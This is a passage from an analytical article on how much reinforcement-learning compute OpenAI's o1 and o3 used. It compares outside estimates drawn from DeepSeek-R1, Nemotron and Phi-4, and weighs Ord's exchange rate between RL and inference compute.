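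The 94% also assumes a ceiling of 100%, because a straight line in log-odds is the S-curve above with that ceiling and a starting score of 0%. Khatri and colleagues instead estimate the ceiling from the data, and it can be lower. If the ceiling for o3's kind of training were 92%, the same two readings would give only about 90% after another tenfold increase. OpenAI reports that o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME with access to a Python interpreter, which is some evidence that the exam itself doesn't impose a limit that low. But OpenAI warns against comparing such results with scores obtained without tools, and the chart may show a model working without them.

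Extrapolating by a factor of ten is ambitious. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested a straight line and an S-curve on RL runs. Both fitted the data very well, with an average R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit), but in mathematics the predictions were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute. At twice o3's compute, the straight line gives about 93% and the log-odds line about 90%, so the choice of curve hardly matters there. According to the same paper, an S-curve typically flattens only late in training, and most compute-limited runs never get that far. A run's results can therefore follow a straight line for a long time before levelling off.

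A curve fitted to o1 and o3 would also not cover changes in the base model, the training problems or the algorithm, and o4 could have differed in all three. Interconnects' newsletter article *How to scale RL* describes the method of Khatri and colleagues as fitting the early part of RL runs to predict the last part, for a given starting model. The article describes this as very far from the scaling laws of pretraining.

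### What the dots leave open

It is unclear whether the dots are checkpoints from one run or the results of separate runs. Ord describes the April chart as o1's "training progress", and OpenAI's description of the September chart also suggests checkpoints. If the dots are checkpoints, the first April dot comes very early in training. At a thousandth of o1's RL compute, a run of 5,000 equal steps would have completed five. A real run would have completed somewhat more, because attempts tend to get longer during training, so early steps use less compute than late ones.

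A smooth curve is weaker evidence if its points are checkpoints from one run than if they are separate runs. Each checkpoint inherits the weights of the one before, so early luck carries forward and the points line up neatly. Separate runs would show how much results vary from one run to the next. They could also have a flatter slope, since a run tuned for a tenth of the compute might do better than a full-length run does a tenth of the way through.

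The join between o1 and o3 is harder to interpret. In the published readings, o3's dots begin about where o1's end. OpenAI may have continued training from o1, or it may have started a new run and plotted only the later part. In its essay on inference compute, Forethought asks developers to plot old and new models over overlapping ranges, so that readers can compare them at the same amount of compute. The same approach would help with RL compute. If o3 had a dot at the same RL compute as the final o1, the difference in height would show how much OpenAI had gained from everything other than compute.

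Without that overlap, a better training recipe looks the same as more compute. Suppose OpenAI improved its data and algorithms so that each FLOP of RL was twice as effective for o3 as for o1. In the equation for the straight line, this replaces C with 2C for o3 and raises its dots by 15.5 × log₁₀(2), or about 5 points. Compute alone would then account for only about 11 of the 15.5 points between o1 and o3. On the livestream, OpenAI credited algorithmic advances as well as scale, and it trained o3 to use tools, so some shift of this kind is likely, but the charts give no way to measure it.

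Both charts also cover only one benchmark, AIME, and Ord knows of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any other test. AIME suits this kind of training unusually well because a program can check its answers. Epoch AI points out that accuracy in DeepSeek's R1 paper also rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps, which gives some outside support for the general shape. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that extrapolations were less dependable for coding and planning than for mathematics, so the AIME slope is a doubtful guide to other skills.

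As far as anyone has reported, neither chart has error bars, and the size of the error depends on how OpenAI ran the test. If OpenAI made one attempt at each of the 30 problems in a year's two AIME exams, a score of 66% would have a standard error of almost 9 points, more than half the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. If it averaged 64 attempts per problem, the part of the error from the model's own randomness would shrink to about 1 point. Small differences in method can also matter. In its September post, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's average score on the 2024 AIME as 12% in the text and 9.3% in the appendix.

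## Estimating absolute compute from models with published details

Outsiders could convert OpenAI's ratio into an absolute amount if they knew how much RL compute either model took. In May 2025, Epoch AI looked for a substitute for that figure in another developer's reasoning model, one that performs about as well as o1 and whose training has been described publicly. The method is to estimate that model's RL compute, assume that o1 took a similar amount, and multiply by ten to estimate o3's.

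Multiplying by ten is the most reliable step, because OpenAI supplied the factor. The estimate is much less reliable, because even DeepSeek, which described its training more fully than most developers, first left out details that changed the token count about a hundredfold. So is the assumption, because models with strong scores can differ several thousandfold in RL compute.

### DeepSeek-R1

R1 is the natural comparison because its scores are close to o1's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the full version of DeepSeek's paper, reports that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and the December 2024 version of o1 scored 79.2%. It lists Codeforces ratings of 2029 for R1 and 2061 for o1.

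In early 2025 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated the compute behind R1-Zero, the first reasoning model in DeepSeek's pipeline. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model V3. Erdil multiplied these quantities:

- 8,000 training steps, which he read from figures in DeepSeek's paper
- 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question, the settings he took from earlier DeepSeek work
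- 4,000 tokens per answer, also read from a figure
- 37 billion active parameters
- 8 FLOP per parameter and token

This comes to 524 million answers, 2.1 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so RL added a little under 20%. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in about 2.66 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which resemble H100s but have slower links between processors. At the same utilisation, the RL stage would have taken about 500,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

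Erdil called the batch settings his biggest source of uncertainty and thought they could easily be too high by a factor of two. He also checked the cost against DeepSeek's prices. At the discounted rate for V3, 2 trillion tokens would cost about $600,000, which leaves room for the cost of updating the weights. But this check assumes the same 2 trillion tokens, so it could not reveal an error in that number.

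### The figures DeepSeek published later

In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that included the missing settings. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. That makes 512 answers per step and 5.3 million in total, about a hundredth of the number Erdil had assumed.

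A misread batch size may also explain Erdil's overestimate. He treated the earlier batch size of 1,024 as a number of questions and multiplied it by 64, but the batch size of 512 in DeepSeek's new settings counts answers. If the earlier figure also counted answers, his method would have given 8.2 million, fairly close to the real total.

At the same time, DeepSeek disclosed that R1 cost $294,000 to train, according to Scientific American's report on the paper's supplement. *DeepSeek-R1* breaks this down into 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself, all priced at $2 an hour. Erdil's estimate of $1 million was therefore about 3.4 times too high, although his estimate of the number of answers was about 100 times too high.

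Both corrections can be right only if DeepSeek's processors did far less arithmetic per hour during RL than during pretraining. Erdil assumed a peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H800. At that speed, the R1-Zero run's 101,000 GPU-hours could deliver at most 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP even at 100% utilisation, which is less than his estimate for the run.

| Way of estimating R1-Zero's RL compute | FLOP | Share of V3's pretraining |
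|---|---|---|
| Erdil's original assumptions | 6 × 10²³ | 19% |
| 101,000 GPU-hours at the 23% utilisation of V3's pretraining | 1.3 × 10²³ | 4% |
| 5.3 million answers, all at the maximum length | 6 × 10²² | 2% |
| 5.3 million answers of 4,000 tokens each | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |

The true number of operations is probably nearer to the last row than to the others. DeepSeek describes answers of hundreds to thousands of tokens, far below the limit of 32,768. The average could still be higher than 4,000, because DeepSeek doubled the limit at step 8,200 and the answers then became much longer. An average between 6,000 and 10,000 tokens would give about 1 to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, plus some for attention over the longer answers. Utilisation would then have been only 2 or 3%, below the 5% that Erdil had considered unrealistic.

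The timing of the run makes such low utilisation plausible. In each round, the model generated 8,192 answers, which DeepSeek split into 16 training steps, so 10,400 steps took 650 rounds. The run lasted about 198 hours, or 18 minutes per round. If the model generated 50 tokens per second, the speed at which Epoch AI says DeepSeek served R1 to users, a single answer at the original length limit would take 11 minutes. A few very long answers in each round could therefore leave most of the 512 processors idle. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an article in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that across the industry, the gap between the first and last finished answers makes it hard to keep all the processors busy.

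This also explains how Erdil's estimate of the duration could be nearly right when his compute estimate was wrong. He expected the run to take 7 to 8 days on 2,048 processors, and DeepSeek took just over 8 days with a quarter as many.

Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, while Epoch AI estimates 20%. The 3.75% figure matches the ratio of GPU-hours, 100,000 for RL to 2.66 million for pretraining. It would be correct as a share of FLOP only if both stages had the same utilisation, and the number of answers generated during RL makes that doubtful. GPU-hours are still the better measure for a lab's budget, since an idle processor costs as much as a busy one.

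Even the GPU-hours depend on which runs count as R1's. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3 instead of continuing to train R1-Zero, fine-tuned V3 partly on cleaned-up R1-Zero outputs, and ran RL again. Counting only R1's own training gives 41,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.5% of V3's pretraining, and treats R1-Zero's run as data production. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI built o1 through similar intermediate models or, if it did, whether it included their compute in o1's total.

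### Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning

Epoch AI also looked at two models from American companies. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model with 253 billion parameters whose benchmark scores are comparable to those of R1 and o1. At the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes, this comes to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia developed the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the RL stage added about 0.4% to the pretraining compute.

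R1-Zero makes the 30% look optimistic. If Nvidia's processors achieved only 3%, the same GPU-hours would correspond to 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated the RL compute for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning by counting tokens, which requires no assumption about hardware utilisation. Microsoft ran 90 RL steps with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem, or 46,080 attempts. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, this is about 460 million tokens. With 14 billion parameters and 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI took the 10,000-token figure from the visual midpoint of a graph and was unsure whether it was the true average. If the attempts were three times as long, the total would still be only a little over 10²⁰ FLOP.

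Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's model is almost 4,000 times its estimate for Microsoft's, though both models have impressive benchmark scores. Epoch AI concludes that good benchmark results alone are weak evidence of how much reasoning training a model received. This weakens the method, because similar benchmark scores are the main reason for treating R1 as a proxy for o1.

### Amodei's remark and other outside estimates

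Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in a January 2025 essay that all companies were spending little on the RL stage and that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He added that companies were working quickly to raise this spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million pays for 500,000 H100-hours, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP at 30% utilisation, and $0.1 million pays for about 5 × 10²² FLOP. If o1's reinforcement learning compute had been in this range, a tenfold increase would put o3's between 5 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

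Epoch AI isn't sure whether Amodei's remark referred to a particular model or was a general illustration, and it presumes that his beliefs about other companies' models are guesses informed by Anthropic's own data. It concludes only that he thought reasoning training had so far cost well below hundreds of millions of dollars (hundreds of millions would correspond to more than 10²⁶ FLOP). That seems the right amount of weight to give the remark. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later disclosed lies between Amodei's two figures, which suggests that he had the right scale for at least one competitor.

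Ord gives an example in which RL brings o1's total to 1.01 times its pretraining compute and o3's to 1.1 times. With his figure of about 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, o1's RL compute would be 10²³ FLOP and o3's 10²⁴. He chose the numbers to show how little compute a tenfold increase can require, and did not derive them from data on either model. He also writes that people widely believe o3's RL took much less compute than its pretraining, but cites no source.

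Patel and AJ write that labs' RL spending in June 2025 was generally small, especially next to pretraining, and that the compute going into RL that year was still in the range of tens of thousands of GPUs. They show no calculation for either claim, and neither is specific to o3. The GPU figure still allows a rough check. If a lab ran 20,000 H100s for 30 days, it would get about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ at 3%.

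These opinions are not all independent. For example, another Epoch AI article contrasts $1 million for R1's RL with the tens of millions of dollars that leading labs often spend on pretraining one model. The $1 million is Erdil's estimate, so the article repeats his error and adds no new evidence about RL spending.

### Three scenarios for o1 and o3

Each scenario below starts from a different amount of reinforcement learning compute for o1 and multiplies it by OpenAI's factor of ten to estimate the amount for o3. All of them assume, for illustration, that pretraining the base model of both took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

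| Scenario | o1's RL compute | o3's RL compute | o3's RL as a share of pretraining | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: o1 matched Epoch AI's estimate for Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.5% | 1.07 times |
| Middle: o1 matched Epoch AI's original estimate for R1 | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 1.26 times |
| High: o1 took ten times the middle amount | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 300% | 3.1 times |

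With the same tenfold increase, reinforcement learning could therefore have been a minor addition to o3's training or have used three times as much compute as pretraining. If the base model took 10²⁵ FLOP, as Ord assumes, all the shares double.

Given DeepSeek's disclosure, R1 no longer belongs in the middle row. Its GPU-hours, converted to FLOP at the utilisation of V3's pretraining, match the low scenario almost exactly. The middle scenario is still possible, but only if o1 used several times as much RL compute as R1. An estimate from the number of tokens puts R1-Zero below every row in the table. If o1 also used only about 10²² FLOP, o3 used about 10²³, or 0.5% of the illustrative pretraining compute.

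The high scenario is hard to fit into the time available. At 30% utilisation, 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 56 million H100-hours, which is nearly four months on 20,000 processors. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and had already shown results from an early version in December. The scenario is still possible, because OpenAI could have started the RL run well before o1's release or used more or faster processors. It would be much less plausible if utilisation were low. At 3%, the same work would take more than three years on 20,000 processors, and even the middle scenario would take almost four months.

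The high scenario would also put o1's RL compute at 30% of pretraining compute, above the 20% that Epoch AI later treated as a likely maximum. A value between the low and middle scenarios fits the evidence best, though the true value could be further below that range than the table suggests.

### Reasons why o1 could differ from the comparison models

o1 was probably larger than R1. Epoch AI infers this from its much higher inference costs. If o1 had three times R1's active parameters, its RL stage would take three times the compute for the same number of tokens. Prices are a poor guide to the real difference. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times DeepSeek's price for R1, but Erdil attributes most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margins. Patel and AJ write that OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to GPT-4o, which would give the two models the same size, but OpenAI hasn't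 published GPT-4o's size either.

A larger o1 would not necessarily mean a larger share of training compute for RL. Pretraining takes about 6ND FLOP and RL about 8ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in that stage. N cancels out of the ratio, so RL's share depends only on how many tokens OpenAI used in each stage.

OpenAI's training efficiency is also unknown and could shift the estimate either way. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek had less compute than OpenAI and so more reason to use it efficiently. But OpenAI pioneered reasoning models and had reportedly worked on them since 2023, which gave it more time to improve its methods. Erdil's best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. If OpenAI needed fewer attempts to teach the same skill, o1's RL compute could be lower than R1's.

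Erdil knew R1's architecture, algorithm and approximate number of steps, but he still overestimated the number of answers a hundredfold because he lacked two settings. Estimates for o1 warrant caution because outsiders know none of these details about it.

Nemotron and Phi learned from the written reasoning of other models before their RL stage began, an advantage o1 may have lacked. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia used reasoning from R1 and Microsoft used reasoning from o3-mini. Fine-tuning on such text takes little compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning set for R1 had about 800,000 examples and 4.3 billion tokens, so two passes through it would take roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of V3's pretraining. Erdil observes that this limited amount of fine-tuning can turn a base model into a competent reasoner, which may be why OpenAI keeps its models' full reasoning secret.

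When OpenAI trained o1, no other company had released a comparable model to learn from, so the small RL stages of Nemotron and especially Phi probably understate the RL compute o1 needed. R1-Zero is a better comparison in this respect, because DeepSeek applied RL to the base model without first fine-tuning it on another model's reasoning. However, OpenAI could have trained o1 on reasoning from its own earlier prototypes, in which case some of the compute would have gone into models it never released.

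None of the estimates includes research runs. DeepSeek's $294,000 covers only H800-hours, so it leaves out the company's earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 processors. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their study of RL methods, and their largest run took 100,000. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reaches a similar conclusion for whole companies, based on figures that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public.

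This makes the estimates a poor guide to the compute OpenAI used to develop o3. It matters less for the scenarios, which concern only the final RL run.

### Distance from the compute frontier

Epoch AI concluded in May 2025 that the reasoning training of o1, and most likely that of o3, still used less compute than the largest training runs, which used 10²⁶ FLOP or more. It thought the gap was probably not many orders of magnitude. It estimated that R1 and Nemotron had both passed 10²³ FLOP, and o1 and especially o3 could have used more. Epoch AI expected the rapid growth of reasoning training to slow within about a year if the gap was less than three orders of magnitude.

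The claim that o3 was below the frontier is well supported. For o3's RL compute to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, o1's would have had to reach 10²⁵, which is half the illustrative pretraining compute and at least 50 times the estimate for R1 from DeepSeek's GPU-hours. Every outside estimate is lower.

The claim that the gap was small has been less certain since DeepSeek's disclosure. The estimate for R1 exceeds 10²³ FLOP only if its processors were used about as fully during RL as during pretraining, and Nemotron's figure depends on a similar assumption. In the low scenario, o3 is still within a factor of 70 of the frontier. If o1 used only as much RL compute as the token count suggests for R1-Zero, o3 was about three orders of magnitude below the frontier, and OpenAI had much more room to scale up RL than Epoch AI thought.

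## How much of o3's improvement the extra compute explains

OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of o1 and o3 in which only RL compute changed. In the best available estimate, Ord concludes that ten times the RL compute did about as much for o3 as letting o1 think three times as long. This probably overstates the effect of the extra compute, because it attributes every other improvement OpenAI made between the two models to RL compute. But the estimate leaves out that RL training also lets a model make use of longer thinking.

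### The gains OpenAI measured

The largest published gain is in competitive programming. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI gives Codeforces ratings for o1, an early o3 checkpoint and several systems in between:

| System | Main change from the row above | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | | 808 |
| o1-preview | RL for reasoning | 1258 |
| o1 | Further training | 1673 |
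| o1-ioi | More RL, mostly on programming problems | 1807 |
| o1-ioi with a filter | Rejects programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with its full selection strategy | Also groups and ranks many attempts | 2214 |
| Early o3 checkpoint | Further RL, no hand-written strategy | 2724 |

o3's rating is 1,051 points higher than o1's, which puts it at the 99.8th percentile of competitors, up from the 89th for o1. The early o3 checkpoint also beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified.

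OpenAI created o1-ioi by resuming RL from the finished o1, which raised the rating by 134 points. Filtering and ranking the model's attempts raised it by another 407 points without further training. OpenAI gives no token counts next to the ratings, so some of o3's lead could also come from longer thinking.

Results from the 2024 informatics olympiad are better evidence that training mattered. With 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points and a later version of o3 scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI drew 10,000 samples per subtask for o1-ioi but about 1,000 per problem for o3, so the extra points did not come from more attempts. They could still have come from longer attempts, and OpenAI submitted the 50 samples per problem on which o3 had used the most test-time compute.

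RL, tool use and thinking length are also hard to separate in principle. When an answer is hard to check, o3 often writes a slow but simple second program, runs both, and compares the outputs. OpenAI says this strategy emerged from RL. It needs a tool for running code and makes the answer longer, so a test without tools or with a tight token limit would stop the model from using part of what RL had taught it.

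The gains across benchmarks suggest that OpenAI changed more than the amount of RL. From o1-preview to o1, the AIME score rose by 30 percentage points and the SWE-bench Verified score by 8.6. From o1 to o3, AIME rose by only about 15 points, while SWE-bench Verified rose by 22.8. AIME scores had less room to rise, but this doesn't explain why the SWE-bench gain almost tripled. A shift in the training problems towards software and tools would explain it. The SWE-bench scores are not fully comparable, though. The older models' scores come from o1's system card, and OpenAI ran o1-preview in an outside program that managed files for it, because it had not trained that model to run code or edit files.

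OpenAI gave its tenfold figure for the o3 it released in April, so the compute ratio is also unknown for the models that produced these scores.

### Ord's exchange rate

Ord avoids some of these problems by asking how much extra thinking would produce the same gain as extra RL. His calculation of October 2025 starts from the two panels of OpenAI's September 2024 chart:

1. The AIME score rises by about 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute and by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute.
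2. Multiplying RL compute by r therefore adds 16.5 × log₁₀(r) points, and multiplying inference compute by t adds 30 × log₁₀(t).
3. The two gains are equal when t = r^(16.5/30), or r^0.55. Ord rounds the exponent to one half, so t is the square root of r.
4. Ten times the RL compute is then worth about 3 times the inference compute, and 10,000 times the RL compute is worth 100 times the inference compute.

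Errors in reading the chart would change the first conversion fairly little, but the second more. If the true exponent were anywhere from 0.45 to 0.6, ten times the RL compute would be worth between 2.8 and 4 times the inference compute, and 10,000 times the RL compute would be worth between 63 and 250 times.

Ord finds that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 also improves from about 20% to 80% on an AIME test with 100 times the inference compute, and that several families of OpenAI models do roughly the same on ARC-AGI-1. He notes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one.

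Ord then tests the exchange rate on o1 and o3, using OpenAI's published curves of accuracy against inference cost. If the rate is right, o3 should match o1's accuracy at about a third of the cost, and Ord finds that it does. This is the most useful part of his analysis, because the curves compare the models at equal cost and come from a different chart.

The test has two weaknesses. Ord uses cost to measure tokens, which works only if OpenAI charged the same price per token for both models. If o3's tokens were cheaper, o3 cut token use by less than two thirds. The threefold gap also includes the effects of everything else OpenAI changed, so ten times the RL compute alone may have been worth less than three times the inference compute.

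At 30 points per tenfold increase, tripling inference compute adds about 14 points on AIME. But a headline score can rise by more than this, because RL also lets a model use longer chains of thought. Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the non-reasoning model it probably came from, and attributes a small gain to RL with chains of equal length and a much larger gain to chains about 30 times longer.

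The same reasoning gives a rough split for o3. OpenAI said in April that it had also increased inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude. If o3 can think usefully for ten times as long as o1, its best score on a test with enough headroom would rise by about 14 points from better reasoning at equal length and by 30 from thinking longer. About a third of the improvement would come directly from RL. The other two thirds would also depend on RL, but users would have to pay for the longer thinking with every answer.

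### Where longer thinking stops helping

Several readers challenged Ord's account. One argued that he had considered only cases where more inference still helps. The reader said that every model eventually reaches a level where longer thinking adds little, and that RL may raise that level. If o1 levelled off at 80% on some test and o3 reached 90%, no amount of extra thinking would let o1 catch up, so the gain from RL would have no equivalent in inference. The reader asked whether Ord would expect xAI's Grok 4 without its RL to match the finished model if it could think 100 times as long.

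Ord replied that he agreed RL makes longer thinking productive and considered this its main benefit. His point was that developers pay for RL once but for the longer thinking each time someone uses the model. His estimate is therefore best read as a price comparison for problems both models can solve, not as a claim that o1 could do everything o3 can. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to his work, reaches much the same view. It accepts that more inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, and adds that RL also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of thinking.

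### Why the RL curve might be shallow

Ord connects the shallow slope with how little a model learns when it gets only one reward per attempt. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

One commenter pointed out that this can't explain the slope. A constant inefficiency, even a factor of 10,000, only moves the curve sideways. A shallower slope requires the inefficiency to get worse as training goes on. The commenter suggested three ways this could happen:

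- **The model gets more answers right.** A result that could go either way carries one bit of information, but if the model succeeds 90% of the time, the average result carries only about half a bit.
- **Attempts get longer.** Each right-or-wrong signal then costs more compute.
- **The model overfits.** It learns more and more about its training problems that doesn't help on the benchmark.

Ord accepted that his explanation did not fit the slope and thought longer attempts partly explained it. He noted that answers from DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew roughly linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the length of an attempt is proportional to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. A score that rises linearly with the logarithm of steps would then rise half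 as fast with the logarithm of compute. More generally, if length grows as the k-th power of steps, the slope falls by a factor of k + 1.

R1-Zero doesn't fit the simple version exactly, because its answers started at 500 tokens instead of zero. Between steps 1,000 and 8,000, the number of steps grows 8-fold and the total number of tokens about 37-fold, which lowers the slope by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2. That reduction is still large enough to explain much of the difference between Ord's two slopes, if o1's attempts grew similarly. Ord said he wasn't sure of the argument and that it rested on some biggish assumptions.

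The explanation matters because developers can control attempt length. The commenter guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain, whereas Ord's estimates imply 3 times as many. The commenter also expected the slope to improve once developers spent more on RL data. At first, RL compute was so cheap that adding more was easier than writing new problems.

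A third objection, raised in February 2026 by a commenter named Peter in reply to Ord, is that public comparisons mix changes in the base model, in post-training and in test settings. This objection applies directly to the threefold gap between o1 and o3. Peter asked for comparisons at fixed budgets and for experiments across several generations of models. He also argued that inference compute can improve later models, because a developer can filter a model's long answers and train the next model on them.

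### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI considers the figure of 10,000 too uncertain to rely on. The axes have no numbers, Ord reads his slopes from a few dots, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Epoch also argues that the slope can vary with the training recipe. In an experiment by Khatri and colleagues, one recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, though the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3.

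Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may not have tried very hard to make RL efficient for o1 and o3, because RL was still a small part of training costs and the returns were good enough without much optimisation. It thinks algorithms, and especially the problems used for training, have probably improved considerably since then. That argument applies to later models and doesn't change the slope Ord measured between o1 and o3.

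The reply also disputes how long extra thinking stays expensive. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 per year. It warns that this may overstate the decline, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

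This trend is another reason to doubt that compute explains the whole threefold gap. OpenAI released o3 four months after the full o1. If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, they fall by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 in four months, which is about 50% to 70% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Part of the trend comes from RL scaling, so subtracting it from the gap would not isolate the effect of compute. But a threefold saving in four months is close enough to the normal pace that a tenfold increase in RL compute isn't needed to explain it.

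### Experiments with published compute

Khatri and colleagues varied one part of an RL recipe at a time and reported the compute for each run, which OpenAI has not done in public. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which they held out 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times, and Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the average pass rate.

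The researchers' first comparisons of training choices took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, on Nvidia GB200 processors. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it by undoing one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. For the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. That run took about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but used newer processors and a much smaller model.

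The experiments separate two things that a single score hides: the ceiling a recipe approaches and how quickly it gets there.

| Change | Effect Khatri and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 52% to 61% |
| Maximum length raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches of problems | Slower start, higher ceiling |
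| Different ways of normalising rewards | Little difference |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model instead of the 8-billion-parameter one | Beats the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute |

In the first row, a change in numerical precision raised the ceiling by 9 percentage points with no change to the training problems. The margin of error for the ceiling is about 2 points, based on three repeated runs of the same recipe. Gains like this can't just be added together, since undoing the precision change in the complete recipe made little difference to the small model. But they are large enough that a few undisclosed improvements to OpenAI's recipe could account for a good part of the difference between o1 and o3.

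The last row matters because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1 and o3 share a base model. If o3 started from a better one, it could have beaten o1 easily without ten times the RL compute. The length result supports the reader who told Ord that RL can raise the level at which more thinking stops helping. Here, though, the researchers raised it by letting the model write longer attempts during training.

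Khatri and colleagues also found that recipes that do better at low compute can do worse at high compute. So even a careful small-scale comparison of the o1 and o3 recipes might have ranked them wrongly.

### What an S-curve implies for a straight line

At the midpoint of the S-curve, where it looks straight, the slope depends on the starting score R₀, the ceiling A and the steepness B:

slope per tenfold increase = (A − R₀) × B × ln(10) / 4, or about 0.58 × (A − R₀) × B

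The slope of the chart determines only the product of the possible gain and the steepness, not each one separately. A slope of 15.5 points per tenfold increase fits a possible gain of 80 points with a steepness of 0.34, or a gain of 40 points with a steepness of 0.67. In the first case the score has much further to rise, and it will rise slowly. Several groups used a straight-line law in 2026, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* describes as a first-order approximation to the S-curve. Fitting a straight line can't separate the possible gain from the steepness either.

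In two of their 16,000-hour runs, Khatri and colleagues found that the steepness, B, was 2.01 and 1.77. When B is 2, the model makes the middle 60% of its possible gain over a fourfold increase in compute. In OpenAI's April chart, the AIME score climbs over a 10,000-fold increase. If the score starts at 0% and has a ceiling of 100%, B is about 0.33. A higher starting score or a lower ceiling would give a larger B, but the dots would then flatten visibly at the ends of the chart.

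So OpenAI's line is much longer and shallower than any curve a fixed recipe produced in these experiments. Perhaps OpenAI kept adding harder problems and longer attempts during training, so that each tenfold step on the chart reflects improvements to the training as well as more compute. Khatri and colleagues, in contrast, reused the same problems many times. Alternatively, a large model that trains on varied problems may improve more gradually. The two sets of results also come from different tests, and Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because early results made the curves less stable. I would not choose between these explanations on the published evidence, but the first fits what OpenAI said about algorithmic advances and new tool training.

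A 15-point gain from one tenfold increase in compute also looks large for a typical RL run. According to Interconnects, RL curves typically rise quickly and then level off slowly, and developers use 10 to 100 times as many samples to get the last few percentage points. If o3's final tenfold increase had only extended o1's run with the same problems and settings, the gain would normally have been smaller.

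Isolating the effect of the extra compute would require two RL runs from the same base model, with the same problems and recipe, one using ten times the compute of the other. The test would then compare the two models at equal numbers of thinking tokens, with and without tools. Only OpenAI could run this test for o3. Outsiders could at best have compared the finished o1 and o3 on new problems at matched token budgets, and even that has become difficult since OpenAI retired o3.

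## Forecasts built on the tenfold step and how later models compare

OpenAI's tenfold ratio covers a single step, from o1 to o3. Forecasters converted it into a growth rate using the four months between the two releases. In May 2025 Epoch AI used that rate to predict that RL compute would soon reach the scale of the largest training runs and then have to grow more slowly. Later that year Ord argued that each further tenfold step would cost far more than the one before. By September 2026 a broad index of capabilities showed no slowdown, but OpenAI had still not published the RL compute of any model.

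### Epoch AI's convergence forecast

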